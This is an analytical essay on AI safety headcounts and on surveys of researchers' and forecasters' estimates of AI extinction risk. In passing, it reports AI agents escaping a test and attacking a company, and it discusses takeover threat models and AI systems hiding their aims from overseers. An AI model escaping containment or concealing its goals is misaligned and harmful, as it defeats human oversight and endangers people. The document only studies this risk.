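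Safety accounts for 8 percent of papers at the leading conferences, while its researchers are less than 1 percent of the field. These figures can both be right if many safety papers come from people who work mostly on other things. Suppose 1,000 researchers each write two papers a year. Five work only on safety and write ten safety papers between them. Another 90 work mostly on other things, but each writes one safety paper. Safety then accounts for 100 of the 2,000 papers, or 5 percent, while full-time safety researchers are 0.5 percent of the people.

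Most of the growth seems to be coming from people outside the dedicated field. The conference count retrieved the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 of them had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list. By its own estimate, the count missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much.

In the imaginary example, the 90 occasional contributors spend half their time on safety, which adds 45 FTEs to the original five. A complete FTE count would therefore also give 5 percent. A count based mainly on safety organisations would miss nearly all of those 45, so the share of papers is some evidence that McAleese's total is too low. The size of the undercount depends on whether papers on topics such as tricking an image classifier should count as work on the danger that worries the specialists.

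Publication counts can also miss a lot of safety work. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* reports that the Georgetown researchers themselves cautioned that not all safety research is published in papers. Many safety researchers write blog posts or internal reports instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify items from the companies' websites by title, covering 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It treats DeepMind's share as the better guide to researchers' time, because a company is more selective about its front page than about a list of papers.

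### Does the ratio show that safety needs more people?

Aschenbrenner and many others use the ratio to argue that one more person can do more good in safety than in ordinary AI research. Effective altruists call a problem neglected when few people work on it, and expect an extra person to achieve more on it, because the first people to work on a problem take the most promising projects.

If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people in a field, each doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress, and an extra person in a field of n people adds an amount proportional to 1/n. With 600 people in safety and 100,000 in AI research, a newcomer to safety would then add about 167 times as much progress as a newcomer to AI research, provided the two problems are equally hard. If progress instead grows with the square root of the number of people, the ratio falls to the square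 root of 167, or about 13. The choice of curve affects the answer more than a recount of researchers would.

The advantage could even disappear. In an online debate held when one estimate put the technical field at about 150 people, a critic argued that newcomers were taking up the best researchers' time and that larger communities become more conformist. He thought most new groups were pursuing ideas at least five years old. His opponent replied that thousands of people could work in hundreds of small organisations, and that 150 was very unlikely to be the ideal number. She was probably right about that, but his worry about supervision still applies, because there are too few senior researchers to train this year's fellows.

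Counting only safety researchers also leaves out the ordinary engineers who make AI systems reliable. If a coding assistant deletes its users' files, its developers will try to fix it whether or not they have heard of alignment. The ratio greatly exaggerates how neglected such faults are. In reply, Aschenbrenner imagines a future system that proposes a business plan too complicated for the owner to tell whether it breaks the law. Customer complaints won't help much with a fault that customers can't detect. But if solutions for today's systems carry over to more capable ones, as those who favour a gradual approach hope, some of this ordinary engineering is alignment work.

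Companies also have commercial reasons to do safety work, since they want models that they can explain to a regulator and that don't embarrass them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's totals imply that safety articles make up about 9 percent of IBM's AI articles, 8 percent of Amazon's and 7 percent of both Microsoft's and Meta's, against 3 percent worldwide. If such companies will hire thousands more safety researchers as soon as the danger begins to cost them money, one extra volunteer today matters less. The usual reply is that a company would bear only a small part of the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a careful company may lose customers to a faster rival. A hiring rush could also come too late, because some research takes years however many people join.

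Another objection is that safety research can speed up AI. Training on human feedback, for example, also made chatbots much easier to sell. Some people in the field suspect that it has done more harm than good so far. One reader of Aschenbrenner's post replied that adding one person to the 100,000 advancing AI makes almost no difference, while adding one to the 300 working on alignment might. This is a good defence of the average newcomer but a poor one of a method that every company adopts. A single idea can speed up AI far more than one person's share of the workforce would suggest, so the risk has to be judged project by project.

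The number of people working on a problem does not show how hard it is, so six hundred researchers could be plenty or far too few. Another reader of the post argued that someone improving AI needs to find only one method that works, while someone making it safe needs to find every way it could go wrong. If that is right, safety might need more people than AI research does. One academic replied to Aschenbrenner that alignment is impossible because people's values conflict too deeply. If so, more alignment researchers would achieve nothing and the effort should go into slowing AI down. Someone answered that a system that reliably obeyed almost any ordinary person would still be tolerable, and this looks like a more realistic target than satisfying everyone.

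Supporters of the neglectedness argument can accept that headcount doesn't show how difficult a problem is. They normally ask how serious the problem is and how much progress is possible, as well as how few people work on it. The ratio is a reason to move more people into safety only for people who already think the danger is substantial and research can reduce it. Nobody knows how many people would be enough. One forum writer compared alignment with difficult problems that people have solved and suggested a minimum of a few thousand full-time equivalents.

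## How worried are AI researchers at large?

Most AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad, but most of them think it probably won't. In the latest large survey, from December 2024, half the respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or less. Yet hardly any researchers mention extinction when asked an open question about AI. People on each side of the debate tend to quote only the finding that supports their view.

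### The four surveys

Most figures that journalists quote about AI researchers' views on extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has run the survey four times, led by Katja Grace. Each time, her team wrote individually to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, so the respondents are AI researchers at large, few of whom work on safety.

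In 2016 the team got 352 replies, from 21 percent of the authors it contacted. It asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will one day exist. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 5 percent for "extremely bad" and 20 percent for "extremely good".

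Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the summer of 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied. They kept the 2016 question and added direct questions about extinction. The median for "extremely bad" was still 5 percent, but the median for "extremely good" had halved to 10 percent. In October 2023 they expanded the survey to authors at six venues, offered each respondent $50, and got 2,778 replies.

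The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of that question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

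| Survey | Invited authors | Respondents | Response rate | Median for extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome only) |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 10%, before exclusions | 10% |

Most of the median's doubling in fourteen months comes from respondents' preference for round numbers. They often answer 5 or 10 percent and seldom 7, so the median stays at 5 until half of them answer 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. In 2023, 47 percent gave at least 10 percent on the general question. With the three versions of the question pooled, the share rose from about 46.5 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024. Chance alone would seldom produce such a difference in samples this large, so worry probably increased, but only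 slightly. The mean on the general question rose by about two percentage points.

Worry has not risen steadily either. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI famous, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2022 figure is less reliable because only 73 percent of respondents finished that survey, compared with 95 percent in 2023.

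The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace of development that September. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts both events. The sample also probably contains too few of the few thousand people who build the most capable systems, because the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers' addresses.

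### The same worry in four wordings

In 2023 almost every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was the question from 2016, and the other was chosen at random from three direct questions.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
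| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred years: future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Share of 100 percent: the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The answers are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since terrorists could also use an obedient system to design a virus. The loss-of-control figure should therefore be no higher than the general one, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap between 47 and 51 percent is small enough to be chance. The medians differ by more because these shares happen to fall on either side of one half. Naming a cause may also make a catastrophe easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

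The means are more troubling, because the format of the question nearly halves the mean while leaving the median unchanged. On the general question the mean was 16.2 percent, a figure Kestin and Soares (2026) also quote in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. When respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent. They also had to assume that machines will surpass people at everything, which should have raised the figure. Some may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad". A likelier explanation for the lower mean is that someone who says 50 percent when asked only about extinction gives a lower number when every point has to come out of the share for good outcomes.

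### What "half say at least 5 percent" means

A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the people who answered gave 5 percent or more. It does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction, although many readers take it that way. If 1,000 researchers all put the chance at 5 percent, the median is 5 percent, but none of them expects extinction. If instead 50 of them are certain of extinction and the other 950 give it no chance, 5 percent of them expect it, but the median is zero. The mean is 5 percent in both cases.

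Journalists have also confused the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported 5 percent as the "mean prediction" of the 2023 survey, but the mean on the general question was more than three times as high.

In the 2024 survey, 26 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25 percent or higher. The share who think it more likely than not can't be larger than that and is presumably much smaller.

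In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. 55 percent of respondents attributed other people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Even so, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016.

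Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54 percent called this, the King Midas problem, very important or among the most important problems in the field. But the group generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, so many of them seem to regard it as real but not urgent.

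The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the 2024 survey a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that an outsider has no consensus to defer to. One of his readers replied that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the chance far smaller. The reader has a point about policy, provided the low estimates aren't really closer to zero. But Hanania is right that nobody should treat 5 or 10 percent as a measurement of the risk. The surveys do refute the common claims that AI researchers agree the danger is imaginary and that they agree it is grave.

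### Few researchers raise it unprompted

Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. About 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The post contrasts this with ESPAI, where the organisers name the catastrophe and then ask how likely it is. The blogger thinks this steers people towards extreme outcomes.

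The UCL survey is almost certainly the one that AI Impacts cites as O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) and criticises in its *FAQ* on survey methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025. It was 53 percent larger than the 2023 ESPAI, with about 4,250 respondents, but only 4 percent of the people invited took part. Grace adds that its organisers chose whom to invite by a method outsiders can't check, reported no steps against non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys. The last criticism is weaker now that AI Impacts has excluded 23 percent of the replies to its own 2024 survey, though removing people who don't belong in the sample is reasonable in either case. ESPAI still has the advantage of a higher response rate, but that rate has fallen from 15 to 10 percent.

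Even if both surveys had reached everyone, their results could differ this much. A computer vision researcher might expect faked videos to spoil elections for the rest of her life, and also think there is perhaps a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction sometime after she retires. She could honestly talk about the videos when asked what worries her about AI, and say 5 percent when asked for the probability of extinction.

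ESPAI suggests that many researchers are like her. In 2023 Grace's team asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh, though more than 30 percent still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

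A less flattering explanation is that some respondents may have had no view about extinction until they read the question, and then typed a number that felt small without being dismissive. Their answers would be sincere but would not reflect an ongoing worry. ESPAI cannot distinguish these people from the vision researcher.

The UCL figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many researchers think extinction is possible. Because it comes from open answers, it is a better guide to how many have extinction at the front of their minds, and that number seems to be small. Prompted answers are more useful for finding out whether researchers would rule extinction out, and most would not.

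### Who didn't answer

In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers contacted at working email addresses did not reply to the survey. Critics suspect non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. For example, researchers who find talk of extinction silly might have deleted the email.

AI Impacts replies that the people it invited could not easily have known what to expect, because the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey. This is convincing evidence that sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they saw the questions about extinction.

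The team also considered the opposite possibility, that people already worried about AI were especially keen to take part. Grace concedes that safety researchers probably are more likely to answer. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median was still 5 percent, so safety enthusiasts can't have produced it. However, many of the answers are probably quick guesses, since people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

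A milder bias is harder to exclude. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The survey would have had the same result, and the same 15 percent response rate, if exactly half of all invited researchers held that view and 17.4 percent of them replied, compared with 12.6 percent of the other half. With a slightly larger gap between those response rates, the true median would be below 5 percent. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities, so even an ordinary interest in the future of AI could have tilted the sample a little. AI Impacts is right that it is "highly implausible" that strongly motivated people account for the 5 percent median, but it has not shown that the median among all AI researchers is 5 percent rather than, say, 3.

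The team looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to compare them. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as high. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for this would raise the overall figure slightly. But the team couldn't tell from public profiles whether non-respondents had different views on AI risk, which is the difference that matters most.

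For comparison, Kestin and Soares put almost the same question to people who had come to Harvard to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. This audience was very different from ESPAI's respondents, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

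In the 2023 survey, nearly 1,600 people who had published at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. That number would be the same even if every researcher who ignored the invitation saw no danger at all. It exceeds even the highest estimate given earlier of how many people work in technical AI safety.

### The organisers and their questions

AI Impacts has close ties to the AI safety community. The affiliations Grace could list on her invitations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI safety, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

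Those names might affect whether a researcher answers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations and saw no pattern in the response rates beyond noise. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Her better argument is that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

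Grace says she has little reason to please any funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. That is a fair answer to a charge of rigging, but few critics make that charge. The more serious concern is that people who think a great deal about extinction will write questions about extinction, even if they are honest.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective for granted, so his refusal is an example of non-response bias.

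Such refusals would have to be very common to change the result. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents in 2024 to explain why they hadn't responded, only twelve did, and two of them mentioned the consequences they feared from such research. Grace says this tiny poll suggests that such reasons could account for about a tenth of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. If they did account for a tenth, and all of those people would have answered below 5 percent while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to about 53 percent, and the median would not change.

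AI Impacts responds to the complaint about slanted questions by saying that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up even as an example. It adds that its four wordings got similar answers. This is only partly convincing. All four wordings mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show what answers a very different format would produce. ESPAI's questions about timing show how much format can matter. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by about 2047, but not every occupation until about 2116.

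The most worrying evidence comes from an experiment on college graduates by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave ordinary percentages. AI researchers who say 5 percent may also mean a tiny probability.

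Grace answers that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, will enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought more about AI gave slightly higher numbers, although they had presumably come across other rare risks while doing so. In both replies, she assumes that people have a probability in mind and report it badly. If they make one up on the spot, the examples they see could change it a lot, and neither format would reveal a settled belief. The effect may be smaller among AI researchers because they are trained in mathematics. AI Impacts could test this by showing the lightning example to a random tenth of its next sample.

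Grace also acknowledges that the direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. Reporting the median as a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone therefore overstates what the researchers said. The combined question is the right one for existential risk in the broader sense, which includes a permanent loss of control.

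### Smaller surveys

Other surveys of researchers suggest that ESPAI's results are at the worried end of the range, but not far from the rest. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the question about five long-run outcomes. They got 524 replies from 2,652 people, a higher response rate than any ESPAI since 2016. The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2 percent. Zhang had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI, so hostility towards the project can't explain the lower figure.

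In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who published on computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, or about 5 percent. Of those who did, 36 percent agreed. A year later the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 72 percent to 17. These results are consistent with a median of a few percent, because someone who sees a 3 percent chance of disaster could still call herself an optimist.

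Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the respondents volunteered or came from the pollster's own contacts, the error could be much larger, so the poll is very weak evidence about AI researchers in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on what may be the same poll, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster. Researchers may well have changed their minds since then, but these results can't show by how much, because the 2023 question offered no option to stop and the Cybernews poll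 covered only 103 people, chosen by an unknown method.

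## How worried are the specialists and the forecasters?

Leading figures in the existential-risk community typically see about a one in four chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control this century. A broader panel of AI experts puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about one in twenty, and the panel's superforecasters put it at about one in forty. The specialists seem more worried, but how much more is unclear because the estimates are for different events.

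### The leaders of the field

The most recent figures for specialists come from a February 2026 survey of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

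Nobody in the sample thought the danger negligible, but their estimates varied widely. Answers from 20 to 29 percent were the most common, and nine people gave 70 percent or more. People at the same meeting can therefore expect opposite outcomes, since someone who says 5 percent expects humanity to be all right and someone who says 95 percent expects near-certain ruin.

Different expectations about how fast AI will advance explain little of this disagreement. Respondents also gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI could do more than 90 percent of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so a linear fit would account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such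 systems exist, or about what the question meant.

The word "disempowerment" caused some of the trouble. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. A third asked how much control most people have over their time today.

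Suppose two people both see a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 20 percent chance that AI systems will permanently run the world but look after human interests. If only one of them calls the second outcome disempowerment, that person will put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 30 percent and the other will put it at 10, although they expect the same things.

The question didn't mention AI either. One respondent was thinking mainly of indirect dangers from new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The group's median for catastrophes caused by AI therefore can't be above 25 percent, and is probably somewhat lower. These people also worry about AI dangers other than misalignment. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly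 towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. But the organisers had asked where extra resources should go, and a person can consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere.

### Whose leaders?

When the organisers published the results online, one commenter objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of opinion, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices. He said they had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the readers, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

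One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. He doubted the memos had mattered much, because attendees' votes soon determined which ones were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

Another commenter thought this missed the point because several groups outside the favoured cluster also worry about existential risk. The commenter's list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers who work on safety. An attendee estimated that about half of the listed groups had been decently represented.

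The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the median is too high. Including more MIRI staff and pause campaigners at the summit would probably have raised the median, and including more academics might have lowered it. The 25 percent figure describes one influential part of the specialist community, and a fair sample of the whole could give a higher or lower figure.

The survey also came before the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Two public statements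 can't show that the typical specialist has become more worried, and Hubinger's number doesn't clearly conflict with the summit's, since a person could hold both.

### Five years earlier

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a similar survey in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30.

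MIRI staff were far more worried than everyone else. Their mean answer to the first of these questions was 80 percent, compared with 28 percent among people who named another employer. Bensinger, though an insider, overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five of the organisations would see more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unsolved technical problems, but only 11 of 19 did on the closest question in his survey.

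His wording also caused confusion, because a future can be wonderful and still fall drastically short of the best possible one. One respondent who answered 50 percent said their answer would be more like 15 percent on a narrower reading.

Another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time. It asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, which should have produced higher answers than a question about misalignment alone. But the answers were lower, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23. This may be partly because only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. People also chose their answers from a list that began at 0.0001 percent and had fourteen options below 10 percent but only two above 90, which may have made small answers feel normal.

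Medians from much the same community in the same period were 10 and 30 percent, so nobody can say whether specialists became more or less worried between 2021 and 2026. The summit's 25 percent lies between the two.

### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a much wider group since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel launched with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some of the policy experts work at safety organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and others at general think tanks such as Brookings. "Expert" here means someone with a strong reputation in a field connected with AI, and most panel members are neither alignment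 researchers nor computer scientists.

The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified through an earlier research tournament on geopolitical events, and the rest through high accuracy on a public forecasting site. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing, so their forecasts probably involved more thought than answers to an ordinary questionnaire.

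In its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports experts' estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Many experts who sound calm about AI may expect it to advance more slowly than the specialists do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters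 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the previous round, experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Their median date, if it happens, was 2050, and the summit's was 2033, though the two groups used different definitions.

But timing can't explain everything, because even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median LEAP expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe this century.

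When the institute asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the superforecasters' median forecast was a 70 percent chance, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. A single airliner crash could meet that threshold. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

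Superforecasters give higher odds than experts do that AI will cause a serious accident, but lower odds that it will kill hundreds of millions of people. In their written explanations, some forecasters said they expected early disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before anything happened on the larger scale, which may be one reason people hold both views. That response depends on an early warning, such as a failing power grid, and an AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it might not give one.

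The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models for the larger catastrophe was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050. One reason the institute gives for taking these forecasts seriously is that a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But the track records of both the models and the superforecasters come from questions that have already been resolved, and neither group has a record on catastrophes decades away.

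Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, but he doubts its forecasts of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated method produces such probabilities, even if forecasters do well on other questions. If they are right, the difference between 2.4 and 5 percent may mean very little.

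### The mistake about the scenarios

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, misstated what one of its forecasts measured, which could mislead anyone using the risk figures. The institute had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The report presented the average expert's answer, 23 percent, as the chance of that scenario by 2030.

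Those are different questions. Suppose an expert sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 percent will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent,

although the chance she gives to rapid progress is 20. Two readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected the report. It explained that it wanted a question it could later score, and argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each of them. That is a fair defence of the report, but at least one superforecaster admitted having misread the question, so the answers themselves are hard to interpret.

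The error doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts, which come from a separate question. But it does mean that weighting the 2 percent and 10 percent figures by the scenarios' supposed probabilities won't give a valid overall risk. The figure to use is 5 percent, the experts' answer without either assumption.

One of the readers also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious. Its 2025 version included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, so someone who expected AI to stall altogether had no scenario that matched their view.

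### Comparing the numbers

The table lists the main results, with AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers in general for comparison. For LEAP, it shows the size of the panel at launch, but not everyone answers every round.

| Group | Sample | Event | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
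| Safety and strategy researchers, Bensinger's survey, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | None | 30% |
| Safety and governance researchers, second survey, about 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% |
| AI researchers at large, December 2024 | 1,580 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
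| LEAP experts, 2026 | 339 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% (slow progress 2%, rapid 10%) |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 60 | The same | 2100 | 2.4% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 339 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 60 | The same | 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP public, 2026 | 1,400 | The same | 2050 | 35% |

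The 20-point gap between the summit's 25 percent and LEAP's 5 percent doesn't measure how much more danger specialists see, because the figures are for different events and neither event includes the other. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, only the summit's event would have happened. A virus that terrorists designed with an obedient AI system would count only as LEAP's event if it killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt. LEAP's event also has a five-year window, and a humanity that dwindled slowly over two centuries under machine rule might never lose a tenth of its members in five years.

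One safety researcher's estimates show how much a forecast depends on whether it is about AI takeover or human extinction. Commenting on the summit survey, he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thinks a takeover would, on average, kill half of the people alive at the time and would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. His implied chance of extinction through a takeover in that period is about 9 percent (0.35 × 0.25).

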